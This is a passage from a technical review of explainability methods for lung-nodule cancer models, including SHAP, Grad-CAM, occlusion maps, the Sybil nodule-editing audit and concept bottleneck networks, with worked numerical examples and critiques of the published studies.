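The gap may reflect different nodules, rating scales or training, but lobulation had lower agreement than spiculation in both studies. Agreement can also be poor for subsolid nodules. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, pairs of readers agreed on the nodule type 81% of the time, on the margin 64% and on the appearance of the ground-glass portion 53%.

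Disagreement between radiologists limits how closely any feature can match their ratings. Suppose two radiologists' spiculation ratings correlate at 0.5 solely because both reflect the true degree of spiculation. A feature that measured spiculation perfectly would then correlate at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with either radiologist's ratings. Averaging the ratings of four such radiologists raises this limit to about 0.89, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The correlation of 0.48 that Choi and colleagues found in 2018 is therefore better than it looks, although still well below both limits.

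A fair benchmark for a computed feature is how well radiologists agree with one another on the same nodules. Wiemker, Bergtholdt and colleagues (2009), in *Agreement of CAD features with expert observer ratings*, found that automatic volume measurements agreed with experts' outlines almost as well as the experts agreed among themselves.

### Where translations break down

**One feature can match several signs.** Yip and colleagues found that sphericity was significantly associated with every rated attribute except calcification. If low sphericity raises a nodule's score, the nodule may have spicules, bulges, a notch or an elongated shape, so a dictionary that lists only one of these for sphericity will often be wrong.

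When a feature belongs to more than one category, the thyroid model in *Learning to Measure and Diagnose* (Zhang, Luo and Cao, 2026) divides its contribution equally among them. If a feature adds 0.6 to the log-odds of cancer and belongs to both shape and margin, each category receives 0.3. The total stays correct, but the equal split is a convention. For a nodule with an ordinary shape and a very irregular margin, the explanation would still attribute half of the feature's effect to shape. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that the category totals are a way to organize the evidence, not predictions of clinical findings.

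**One sign can need several features.** Spiculation involves the number, height and sharpness of spikes, and no single feature captures all three. Part-solid texture also needs several features, because neither the mean density nor the spread of densities shows whether the dense voxels form one solid portion or many scattered specks. Identifying it also requires a measure of how those voxels are arranged. The explanation should present these features together, since none of them means "part-solid" alone.

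**A computed feature may match a radiologist's term in only one type of nodule.** Yip and colleagues found that high median density was associated with both calcification and solid texture. In a solid nodule, an unusually high median may therefore indicate calcium, which is often a benign sign. In a part-solid nodule, it more likely indicates a larger solid portion, which suggests invasion. Yip and colleagues also found uneven texture both in tumors with air-filled cavities and in those with ground glass, so it is ambiguous too. Entries for density and texture would need a separate meaning for each nodule type, with each meaning checked against radiologists' ratings.

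## Tracing a prediction to features or image regions

A feature with a sound clinical name can serve as a reason for a prediction once the software shows how much the feature raised or lowered that particular score. In a short weighted sum, each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. Random forests and neural networks need a post hoc explanation method.

### From a weighted sum to SHAP values

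Consider a small logistic regression for lung nodules:

log-odds of cancer = −2.0 + 0.9 × diameter + 0.6 × spiculation + 0.4 × entropy

Each input is the number of standard deviations by which the nodule lies above or below the average. An average nodule therefore has a value of 0 for all three inputs, log-odds of −2.0 and a risk of 12%. Now take a nodule that is larger and much more spiculated than average, with slightly lower entropy:

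| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution to the log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.9 | × 2.46 |
| Spiculation | 1.5 | 0.6 | +0.9 | × 2.46 |
| Entropy | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | × 0.82 |

The contributions add up to +1.6, which raises the log-odds from −2.0 to −0.4 and the risk from 12% to 40%. A doctor can see that diameter and spiculation contributed equally and entropy contributed little.

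Few models are this simple. A random forest might respond to spiculation only in nodules above a certain size, so the effect of spiculation depends on whether the calculation has already taken size into account. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, handles this with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average one. The rule adds the features in every possible order, notes how much the prediction changes when a given feature arrives, and averages those changes:

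φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group. |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the model's output given only those features. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

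Diameter adds 0.9 to the example's log-odds whichever features come before it, so its SHAP value is +0.9. For a weighted sum, SHAP therefore only returns contributions that can be read directly from the model. But diameter's contribution in percentage points depends on the order. The table uses average values for missing features to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Features already included | Risk without diameter | Risk with diameter | Increase (points) | Share of orders |
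|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 25.0% | 13.1 | 1/3 |
| Spiculation | 25.0% | 45.0% | 20.0 | 1/6 |
| Entropy | 10.0% | 21.4% | 11.4 | 1/6 |
| Spiculation and entropy | 21.4% | 40.1% | 18.7 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 15.8 points. Spiculation also gets 15.8 points and entropy gets −3.5, and the three values together account for the rise from 12% to 40%. SHAP values always add up to the change in the prediction, but the numbers depend on the scale, so a display should be labeled as using log-odds or percentage points.

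Three features form only 8 groups, while 15 form 32,768. KernelSHAP, a popular version of the method, estimates the SHAP values by evaluating a sample of the groups.

### When similar features share the credit

Suppose the developers add volume to the model, and volume rises and falls almost exactly with diameter. The training data then cannot settle how to divide the weight of 0.9 between the two. For the nodule in the example, which is one standard deviation above average on both, each of these versions gives the same risk:

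| Version of the model | SHAP value of diameter | SHAP value of volume | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter only, weight 0.9 | +0.9 | – | 40% |
| Weight split equally, 0.45 each | +0.45 | +0.45 | 40% |
| Weights of 1.9 and −1.0 | +1.9 | −1.0 | 40% |

In the second version, diameter gets half as much credit as before, so spiculation, at +0.9, now looks twice as important. In the third, the nodule's large volume appears to make cancer less likely. Each set of SHAP values correctly describes its own model, but none of them measures how much size matters for cancer.

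One remedy is to add up the contributions of related features and show a single line for size, which is +0.9 in all three versions, but someone still has to decide which features belong together. Another is to drop near-duplicates before training, but the explanation then shows whichever feature was kept, and features with a correlation of 0.8 usually remain in the model.

Correlation also affects how the software fills in missing values. To find the effect of diameter, it may combine the diameter of a 20 mm nodule with the volume of a 6 mm one. A weighted sum can handle this impossible nodule, but a random forest or neural network was not trained on anything like it, so the SHAP values may be calculated partly from meaningless outputs.

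### What a SHAP value does not show

A SHAP value measures how much a feature contributed to a model's prediction, not whether the feature causes cancer. If a model has learned to associate one hospital's scanner noise with cancer, noisy texture will have a large positive SHAP value in that hospital's patients, even though reducing the noise would not change anyone's risk.

SHAP also does not show whether the prediction is correct. The contributions of +0.9, +0.9 and −0.2 would be the same if a biopsy later showed that the nodule was benign. They would also be the same if the software had mistaken a vessel for a spicule or a thicker slice had altered the entropy, because SHAP does not check whether the feature values are accurate.

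SHAP also cannot show what a feature means biologically. Feng, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiomics-machine learning model for predicting invasiveness of subcentimeter subsolid lung adenocarcinoma*, used SHAP to rank the features of a model for nodules of up to 1 cm. They interpret one top feature, which measures dark zones in a wavelet-filtered image, as an indicator of necrosis (dead tissue), and another, the minimum of a Laplacian-of-Gaussian image, as suggesting trapped air. SHAP uses only feature values and model outputs, so it cannot support either interpretation, but comparing the features with the removed tissue could. They also interpret a third top feature, flatness, as reflecting an irregular shape, but it only compares the nodule's shortest axis with its longest, so a smooth disk is flat too.

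### SHAP in nodule studies

Studies of nodule models often present SHAP as the answer to the black-box problem. Besides Feng and colleagues' work, recent examples include Liu and colleagues' low-dose CT model from Milan. *Radiomic model with SHAP-based interpretability for predicting invasiveness of pure ground-glass nodules* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers surgically removed nodules. *LungCraft* (Kodipyaka, Suganya and Johnson, 2026) combines radiomic features with a neural network.

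| Study | Sample | What the model predicts | Features used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 1,187 nodules from 400 patients in each run | A radiologists' rating of at least 4 out of 5 | 15 of 851 | 0.88 |
| Feng and colleagues | 177 patients, and 83 from another hospital | Invasive cancer | 10 of 2,264 | 0.84 internal, 0.78 external |
| Sheng and colleagues | 235 patients with one nodule each | Invasive cancer | 8 of 1,834, and two density measures | 0.83 |
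| Kodipyaka and colleagues | 61 patients, and 1,440 in two external collections | Malignancy | 14 radiomic features and 512 learned ones | 0.93 internal, 0.91 and 0.92 external |

For the Milan model, Liu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random samples of LIDC-IDRI patients. A random forest with 15 features had an average sensitivity of 0.81 and specificity of 0.83. Their SHAP ranking, led by the longest axis, sphericity and a wavelet texture feature, comes from only one of the ten runs.

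The other runs suggest how far to trust this ranking. Feature selection picked the longest axis in all ten runs and sphericity in five. It picked wavelet texture features 73 times in total, but these picks were spread across 43 different features. A doctor using the model from another run would still have seen the longest axis in the explanation, but probably a different wavelet feature.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the wavelet feature adds information invisible to the naked eye. Because the model was meant to predict ratings that radiologists made by eye, such information could help only if it tends to accompany something the radiologists saw.

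The most influential feature in Sheng and colleagues' model for pure ground-glass nodules was "log_sigma_2_0mm_3D_firstorder_Range." It is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the nodule after applying a Laplacian-of-Gaussian filter with a width of 2 mm. They interpret a high value as a sign of uneven density inside the nodule, which they associate with densely packed cells and invasive growth.

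However, the range depends on only two voxels, and a larger nodule has more voxels that could hold an extreme value. In the training data, invasive nodules averaged nearly twice the volume of the others (527 vs. 287 mm³), so the feature may partly track size. Its benefit is also uncertain, because on 71 test nodules the AUC of 0.83 was not statistically significantly different from the 0.73 of a simpler model with only two density measures.

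One of the study's two worked examples explains why the model predicted that a nodule was less likely to be invasive. The main reasons are the range just described, the interquartile range of a square-root-transformed image and a measure of zones in a logarithm-transformed image. A radiologist could not check any of these on the scan. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP alone did not make the model clinically interpretable, and that they had to relate the model's features to known pathology.

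LungCraft feeds 526 numbers into its final layers, 512 learned by two neural networks and 14 from radiomics. SHAP covers only the 14 radiomic features, so it doesn't show doctors what the other 512 numbers contributed. It ranks entropy first, followed by surface-to-volume ratio, contrast, sphericity and homogeneity.

The 14 features also include sphericity and compactness, which can be calculated from each other, so the credit given to sphericity depends on how the network happened to divide its weights between the two. Kodipyaka and colleagues interpret a high surface-to-volume ratio as a sign of a complex, aggressive shape, but the ratio also depends on size.

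The accuracy figures call for caution. The internal test set had only about nine patients, and it is unclear where the benign cases needed to calculate an AUC came from. The article describes all 61 patients as having adenocarcinoma, and one of its external collections, NSCLC-Radiomics, is named after non-small cell lung cancer.

None of these studies tested whether the SHAP explanations helped clinicians. LungCraft had two reviewers experienced in medical imaging look at six of its heat maps, but it did not measure their decisions. In the other three studies, radiologists outlined, rated or classified nodules but did not use the explanations. Feng and colleagues' model is a logistic regression, so its weights already contained everything SHAP showed about it.

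### How heat maps are made

A deep network that works directly on voxels has no named features to rank, so explanations usually show where it found its evidence. Grad-CAM, the best-known method for making heat maps, uses one of the network's last convolutional layers. This layer holds a set of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to a pattern the network has learned. The software then takes three steps:

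1. It calculates how much the cancer score would change if each value in a feature map rose slightly, and averages these gradients to get one weight for the map.
2. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the maps together.
3. It sets negative totals to zero, then stretches the result over the scan as colors.

In symbols, with y as the score, Aₖ as feature map k and Z as the number of cells in it:

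αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(cell)

heat = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose one feature map responds to dense tissue and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to smooth borders and has a weight of −0.5. The scan contains a nodule and an old scar:

| Region | Dense-tissue map | Smooth-border map | Weighted total | Heat shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 4 | 1 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Scar | 1 | 2 | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 0 |

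The map highlights the nodule but does not show that density raised the score and the border lowered it. The scar counted as evidence against cancer, yet it looks the same on the map as a region that had no effect. When a network in *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) confidently mistook cancers for normal tissue, its maps showed no relevant activation, so a reader had no highlighted region to question.

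The grids are also coarse. LungCraft's three-dimensional network reduces a cube 64 mm wide to 8 × 8 × 8 cells, each about 8 mm across. A 6 mm nodule fits inside one cell, so a heat map from that layer cannot separate its border from its center.

An occlusion map measures more directly how much each part of the scan affects the score. The software covers a small block of the scan, runs the network again and records how much the score changes, then repeats this for the next block. Covering a scan of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels with blocks 4 voxels wide, without overlap, takes 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 runs. The method is slow, and it can miss evidence that appears in several places. If a nodule has spicules all around it, hiding one may barely change the score because the network still responds to the others.

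### How far to trust a heat map

The original paper, *Grad-CAM* (2016), tested the fidelity of its maps by comparing them with occlusion maps. Over 2,510 ordinary photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.25. This was higher than the 0.17 to 0.22 for competing methods, but still weak.

Medical studies more often check whether the heat falls on the lesion. LungCraft reports that its heat maps covered an average of 83.5% of the marked tumor in six cases, counting every voxel above half the maximum heat. It reports coverage of only 71.2% at a lower threshold of 0.3, which is impossible under its own formula because lowering the threshold can only add voxels to the highlighted area. The two reviewers agreed on the clinical relevance of five of the six maps. The article gives a kappa of 0.45 for this agreement, but the ratings it lists give a kappa of 0. One reviewer called every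 map relevant, so chance alone would produce the same agreement.

Even a correct overlap figure would not show whether the explanation is faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), networks identified pituitary tumors with over 94% accuracy, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumor less than 13% of the time. The heat maps alone cannot show whether the networks used other parts of the image or the maps misidentified the parts they used.

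Explanations can also differ between networks that make nearly the same predictions. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three kinds of network to recognize cancer in 1,190 lung CT images. They explained the predictions with LIME, which hides random combinations of image patches and fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's score from which patches are still visible. The networks' scores correlated with one another at about 0.99, but their explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25.

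Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reached the same answers using different parts of the image. They may be right, but LIME depends on random sampling, and they do not report how well two LIME explanations of the same network agree, so some of the disagreement could come from LIME. They also found that when a network was wrong, the highlighted patches lay mostly outside the lungs. Patches there could be a useful warning sign, although the most accurate network would have made only about two errors on a test set of a tenth of the images.

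### What radiologists see in a highlighted region

Even with a faithful heat map, the radiologist must work out what the highlighted area is. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, tested whether radiologists agree on this. At a 2019 radiology conference, 36 radiologists looked at 20 lung CT cases with occlusion maps from a cancer-detection network. Half the cases were malignant, and the network had misclassified five of the 20. The radiologists drew boxes around the regions they considered important and described them in the words they would use in a report.

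Their 1,009 annotations covered 41 distinct regions. The annotators agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel," in only five regions (12%). They agreed almost perfectly on vessels and on an area of diaphragm or rib, but not on nodules. This standard was strict, and average agreement was higher, at 72% in benign cases that the network classified correctly and 70% in malignant ones. Average agreement fell to 66% and 50%, respectively, in misclassified cases, where an explanation would be most useful, but neither drop was statistically significant.

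The radiologists described regions in malignant cases as spiculated or irregular far more often than regions in benign cases. But in the three benign cases that the network had classified as malignant, they used words such as "adenocarcinoma" and "lobulated" more often than in the other benign cases. Those nodules may have looked suspicious. The radiologists also knew the network's prediction, which may have influenced what they wrote.

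The experiment probably understates how well radiologists would agree in practice, because they saw only one slice per case and normally scroll through the whole scan. It also had no comparison without the maps, so it cannot show whether highlighting a region increased or reduced agreement. Gandomkar and colleagues suggest that software should add a description to each highlighted region, possibly by learning from existing radiology reports.

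### Matching learned features to readable ones

Describing a region in words requires linking those words to what the network computed. The last layers of a network produce numbers called deep features, which are identified only by their position in a list. In *Explaining Deep Features Using Radiologist-Defined Semantic Features and Traditional Quantitative Features*, Balagurunathan, Gillies and colleagues (2019) compared deep features with attributes rated by radiologists and with conventional measures of size, intensity and texture. They could explain 26 features from an existing network, Vgg-S, and 12 from a network they had trained themselves, and they concluded that these features can have recognizable definitions.

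The approach gives developers a starting point for finding out what a network has learned. As an explanation for doctors, it has the same weakness as the feature dictionaries, since a correlated feature may measure something else. Even a perfect match between a deep feature and rated spiculation would not show that the feature affects the diagnosis, because the network's later calculations could give it almost no weight. Testing this would require changing the feature, or the spicules in the image, and checking whether the score changes.

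### Editing the scan: the Sybil audit

*Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2026) applied this idea to entire nodules. Sybil is a deep network that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from one low-dose CT scan. Its developers trained it on more than 28,000 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, and several groups have since confirmed its accuracy in other populations. The audit examined what the risk estimates depend on by removing nodules from scans and inserting them elsewhere.

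They edited the images with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to rebuild images from degraded versions. To remove a nodule, they blanked it out and had the generator fill the gap. Nodules occupy a tiny part of the lungs, so the generator almost always fills the gap with healthy tissue. To insert a nodule, they pasted in one from another patient, partly degraded it with the generator's noise process and had the generator blend it into the surrounding tissue.

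Two radiologists then tried to distinguish 20 edited pieces of lung from 20 real ones. Their accuracy was 57%, not significantly better than guessing. To check whether Sybil could detect traces of editing that people cannot see, the researchers replaced random areas of lung away from nodules. Sybil's output barely changed.

**Removing nodules.** For a scan with several nodules, the researchers created a version for every possible combination of nodules and ran Sybil on each. They then used an extension of Shapley values that gives pairs of nodules their own contribution. Suppose a scan has two nodules and produces these log-odds:

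| Nodules left in the scan | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 |
| A only | −2.0 |
| B only | −2.5 |
| Both | −0.9 |

Nodule A contributes +1.0 and nodule B contributes +0.5. Added to the background risk, these should give −1.5, but the actual result is −0.9, so the pair together contributes another +0.6. Ordinary SHAP would hide this interaction by splitting the 0.6 equally between the nodules. In most real scans, the individual contributions alone reproduced Sybil's output almost perfectly, so a doctor could read the result as a background risk plus an amount for each nodule.

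Some of the sums made clinical sense. In one false alarm, nodules accounted for 60% of the risk, mostly because of a large, dense nodule that a radiologist would also have found suspicious. In another patient, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, which an accuracy test would count as a success, but the nodules' total contribution was close to zero and the estimate came almost entirely from the rest of the scan.

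**Cues outside the nodules.** The researchers also removed regions that Sybil's attention mechanism had singled out. This mechanism gives some parts of the scan more weight than others, and the developers had trained it to match areas marked by experts. Even so, it sometimes pointed to objects that have nothing to do with lung cancer:

- two ECG electrodes on the chest, which together accounted for half of the predicted risk in a patient without cancer;
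- what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, pressed between the patient and the scanner table;
- a metal object behind another patient's back;
- a goiter, which is an enlarged thyroid gland;
- part of a patient's chin, which lowered the predicted risk.

Electrodes may have been more common in seriously ill patients, so Sybil could have learned to associate them with cancer. A heat map might have highlighted the electrodes too, but removing them showed how much they contributed to the predicted risk.

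The researchers placed each of 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 patients' scans, roughly 200,000 insertions in all. Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes, in line with the Brock model, and equally to the left and right lungs. It tended to respond less to nodules close to the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. Distance from the pleura explained only 7% of the variation, but malignant nodules lost influence near the edge while benign ones did not. This is worrying because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, usually starts in the outer part of the lung. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that the cause is the zeros the network adds around the border of an image during its calculations.

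The audit found electrodes, snaps and other objects affecting scores in individual cases, but the researchers do not estimate how many patients these faults affect or how often they lead to a wrong result. The editing also worked poorly on unusually large nodules. The method needs only scans and the network's scores for them, so outside auditors could apply it to commercial products such as Optellum's without seeing how the network works.

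## Models that predict through radiologist-rated attributes

A concept bottleneck model computes the risk from estimated attributes such as spiculation, rather than explaining a score after it has been computed. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can change it and get a new score.

### From image to attributes to risk

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write the two steps as:

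ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of estimated attributes (the "concepts") and ŷ is the prediction. In most designs, g is a large neural network and f is much simpler. The attributes are the bottleneck because f receives only a handful of numbers, while a 50 mm cube of lung contains 125,000 voxels at 1 mm spacing.

Suppose f is a logistic regression with three inputs, and radiologists rate spiculation and lobulation from 1 (none) to 5 (marked):

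log-odds of cancer = −6.0 + 0.15 × diameter in mm + 0.6 × spiculation + 0.4 × lobulation

The network misses fine lines at the edge of a 12 mm nodule and rates its spiculation as 1. The radiologist sees the lines and changes the rating to 4.

| | Diameter | Spiculation | Lobulation | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's estimates | 12 mm | 1 | 2 | −2.8 | 6% |
| After the correction | 12 mm | 4 | 2 | −1.0 | 27% |

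The software only has to rerun f, so the new risk appears at once. Here it crosses both the 10% and 20% thresholds that some doctors use to decide on a biopsy. With a heat map, a doctor who thinks the network got the border wrong cannot correct it.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described three ways to train such a model in 2020:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the radiologists' ratings, and separately teaches f to predict the diagnosis from the ratings themselves.
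- Sequential training teaches g first, then trains f on the estimates that g produces.
- Joint training teaches both at once, by minimizing λ × (error in the attributes) + (error in the diagnosis).

The number λ sets how much the radiologists' ratings influence training. If it is 0, they have no influence, and the model is an ordinary black box with attribute names attached to one of its layers. Even with a larger λ, joint training can adjust the network's spiculation score to improve the diagnosis as well as to match the radiologists' ratings.

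### Early designs: HSCNN and ConRad

Shen, Han and colleagues (2018) presented HSCNN in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, and a journal version followed in 2019. HSCNN was one of the first attribute-based networks for lung nodules, though it had no real bottleneck. It predicts malignancy and five yes-or-no attributes from a 40 mm cube around the nodule: calcification, sharp margin, roundness, solid texture and subtlety. The researchers left out spiculation and lobulation because the LIDC-IDRI ratings for them have known faults.

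HSCNN predicts malignancy from general image features produced by the network's early layers and from values in a hidden layer of each attribute's branch. No one can interpret either set of numbers. The five attribute predictions that HSCNN displays are not inputs to the malignancy score, so changing one of them would not change the score.

HSCNN predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.847 for the same network without the attribute branches. The gain was small but appeared in all four rounds of cross-validation. HSCNN predicted some attributes much better than others, with AUCs of 0.93 for calcification, 0.85 for texture, 0.80 for subtlety, 0.78 for margin and only 0.57 for sphericity, which is close to chance. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the network got four of the five attributes wrong but correctly classified the nodule as benign. In another, it got all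 five right but classified a benign nodule as malignant. Using the predicted attributes to decide how far to trust the malignancy score would have misled a radiologist in both cases.

Later work casts doubt on whether learning attributes reliably improves diagnosis. Narayanan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, trained one network to predict malignancy alone and another to predict malignancy, spiculation and lobulation together. The data were 3,918 annotations by individual radiologists, from 742 LIDC-IDRI patients. Adding the two attributes did not clearly improve the malignancy predictions on 112 held-out patients.

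ConRad, which Brocki and Chung introduced in 2023, passes only named quantities to its final classifier. They used 854 LIDC-IDRI nodules, 442 classed as benign and 412 as malignant from the radiologists' ratings. A neural network estimates eight attributes: diameter and all the usual LIDC-IDRI attributes except internal structure. PyRadiomics adds 107 radiomic features. Diameter appears in both sets, so they removed one copy. The lasso then reduced the remaining 114 features to five attributes and seven radiomic features.

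| Inputs to the final classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attributes and radiomic features (12 selected) | 0.896 |
| Attributes alone | 0.895 |
| Radiomic features alone | 0.883 |
| None (end-to-end network) | 0.891 |

The first three rows are for logistic regression with the lasso. ConRad scored 0.896 and the end-to-end network 0.891, a difference of about four nodules out of 854, so the two are practically equal. Two black-box networks from other groups had reached 0.927 and 0.953 on LIDC-IDRI. Adding the radiomic features to the attributes classified about one more nodule correctly, which is too little to justify seven extra numbers that a radiologist may be unable to picture.

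Brocki and Chung point out that a clinician who sees a wrong diameter can correct it and get an updated prediction. This works in a model that uses only attributes, but in the combined model the correction would be incomplete, because any selected radiomic feature that also depends on size would keep its old value.

They also tested the attributes on the size-matched nodules of LUNGx, an external dataset. The AUC was 0.67, about the same as the 0.68 of the best entry in the original LUNGx competition. They could not use ConRad's radiomic features because LUNGx has no nodule outlines.

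### Showing an example for each attribute

A predicted spiculation rating of 4 is easier to judge next to a nodule that radiologists rated 4. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2023) builds this comparison into a network called Proto-Caps. The network represents each of the eight LIDC-IDRI attributes with a "capsule," a group of 16 numbers that describes the attribute in more detail than a single rating could.

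For each possible rating of an attribute, the network also learns two prototypes, which are capsules of typical nodules. Training pulls a nodule's capsule toward the nearest prototype with the correct rating and pushes it away from prototypes with other ratings. Every ten passes through the training data, the software replaces each prototype with the capsule of the most similar training nodule, so that every prototype corresponds to a real CT image. When the network assesses a new nodule, it finds the nearest prototype for each attribute, then displays that prototype's image and reports its rating. If the image displayed for "marked spiculation" looks nothing like the patient's nodule, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the result.

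Proto-Caps predicted malignancy ratings with 93.0% accuracy and attribute ratings with accuracies from 87.9% for lobulation to 99.8% for internal structure. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within one point of the average rating. This is a generous standard on a five-point scale, because a program that always answered 2 would be correct for every nodule rated from 1 to 3. Internal structure is even easier to predict, because nearly all nodules have the same rating for it.

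The researchers then trained the network without attribute ratings, and it still predicted malignancy with 92.4% accuracy. They conclude that the attributes add interpretability without harming performance. The result also shows that the eight capsules can carry the information needed for diagnosis without representing named attributes such as spiculation or margin. Gallée et al. (2024) later tested Proto-Caps explanations with radiologists in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*.

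*Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2025) introduces HierViT, a successor to Proto-Caps based on a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and learns which ones to weigh most heavily. HierViT has a separate layer for each attribute, such as spiculation or margin, so it can show a rating, an example nodule and a heat map for each one. Its accuracy for malignancy was 94.8%, compared with 91.6% for a plain concept bottleneck model on the same data.

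HierViT also lets a user correct an attribute. The software replaces the attribute's hidden vector with that of a typical prototype for the chosen rating, then recalculates the malignancy score in under 20 milliseconds. To test the most that corrections could achieve, the researchers changed every wrong attribute to match the radiologists' ratings. Accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.6%, so most of the wrong diagnoses remained wrong. Nearly all of the gain came from the first three corrections, usually to spiculation, calcification and lobulation.

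As Gallée and colleagues acknowledge, HierViT computes malignancy from the hidden attribute vectors, not from the displayed ratings. Two nodules that both show "spiculation 4" can therefore have different vectors, which give the malignancy prediction different inputs. The researchers also tested a stricter version that replaces each vector with its nearest prototype before computing malignancy. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 94.4%, but its lobulation ratings were less accurate (88.7% instead of 94.3%). This version seems better suited to a clinic because it bases the diagnosis on the same examples it displays. However, HierViT has up to 16 prototypes for the same rating, so the choice among them might still carry information about malignancy that the rating doesn't show.

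### Training with 20 annotated images

Attribute models need ratings that radiologists do not record in routine reports. In *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the number of annotated images needed to 20, taken from LIDC-IDRI. They trained a diffusion-based image generator to produce nodules with requested attributes. The generator learned what the attributes look like from the 20 annotated images and what nodules look like in general from thousands of images without attribute ratings. It then produced 2,000 artificial nodules, each labeled with its requested attributes.

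They trained HierViT on different mixtures, always with malignancy ratings for all the real images:

| Images with attribute ratings | Average attribute accuracy | Malignancy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real | 80.1% | 90.9% |
| 20 real and 2,000 artificial | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| 19,713 real | 95.0% | 94.8% |

The artificial images made up most of the difference in attribute accuracy and about half of the difference in malignancy accuracy. Increasing the number of artificial images to 20,000 lowered attribute accuracy to 91.9% and malignancy accuracy to 90.3%. The generator also learns each attribute from only 20 examples, so if none of them shows a particular kind of spiculation, its artificial nodules may not either.

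### Asking a vision-language model about an attribute

Another way to obtain attributes is to train a model on images and text together. Zhuang, Tabatabaei and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Early Lung Cancer Detection*, adapted CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match ordinary pictures with their captions. They used 1,246 nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, for which radiologists had rated 19 descriptors of the nodule and surrounding tissue, and added 2,625 lesions from LIDC-IDRI. Google's language model Gemini turned each set of ratings into sentences like those in a radiology report.

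CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes a nodule's list more similar to the list for its own description and less similar to the lists for other nodules' descriptions. Zhuang's group also trained the model to predict a lung cancer diagnosis within one year. The model needs only the scan to assess a new patient.

To classify the margin, the software encodes sentences such as "This nodule margin is smooth" and "This nodule margin is spiculated" as numbers. It measures how similar each sentence's numbers are to the image's, then converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. The sentence with the largest share is the answer. This method doesn't require training a separate classifier for margins, and a user could ask about any property that can be described in a sentence.

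The model will produce an answer to every such question, including those it cannot answer well:

| Descriptor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sharpness of the margin | 0.86 |
| Attachment to the pleura | 0.84 |
| Type of margin | 0.81 |
| Solid, part-solid or ground-glass | 0.81 |
| Shape | 0.67 |
| Reticulation | 0.41 |
| Necrosis | 0.11 |

An AUC of 0.11 is much worse than guessing, but only 0.4% of the nodules had necrosis, so the test set probably contained about one nodule with necrosis. Zhuang and colleagues blame such imbalances for the poor results on internal features. They also suspect that the model matches images to text mostly by descriptors that indicate malignancy. If so, it may tend to match a suspicious-looking nodule with any suspicious-sounding sentence, and its answers would partly duplicate the cancer score.

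The cancer predictions remained accurate for patients from other hospitals, with an AUC of 0.89 on the Duke screening scans, where Sybil had 0.87, and about 0.77 on two smaller collections. However, the model computes the cancer risk from features extracted from the image, not from the answers to the questions. As in HSCNN, the answers describe the nodule alongside the score, and correcting one would not change the predicted risk.

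One comparison in the study favors a true bottleneck model, which predicts only through the rated attributes. A logistic regression that used only the radiologists' descriptors had an AUC of 0.888 on the trial's test patients, compared with 0.885 for the vision-language model and 0.811 for a version trained on images alone. The descriptors contain enough information for a good prediction when a radiologist supplies them, but the difficulty is getting software to estimate them.

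*FZ-VLM* (2026) brings language models closer to the bottleneck structure. One model extracts a nodule's attributes from the CT image, and a separate language model writes the description and follow-up recommendation from those attributes alone. A reader can trace a recommendation back to a particular finding, and developers can test each model on its own. If the first model gets an attribute wrong, the second would still write a fluent but wrong recommendation.

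### Attributes from CT foundation models

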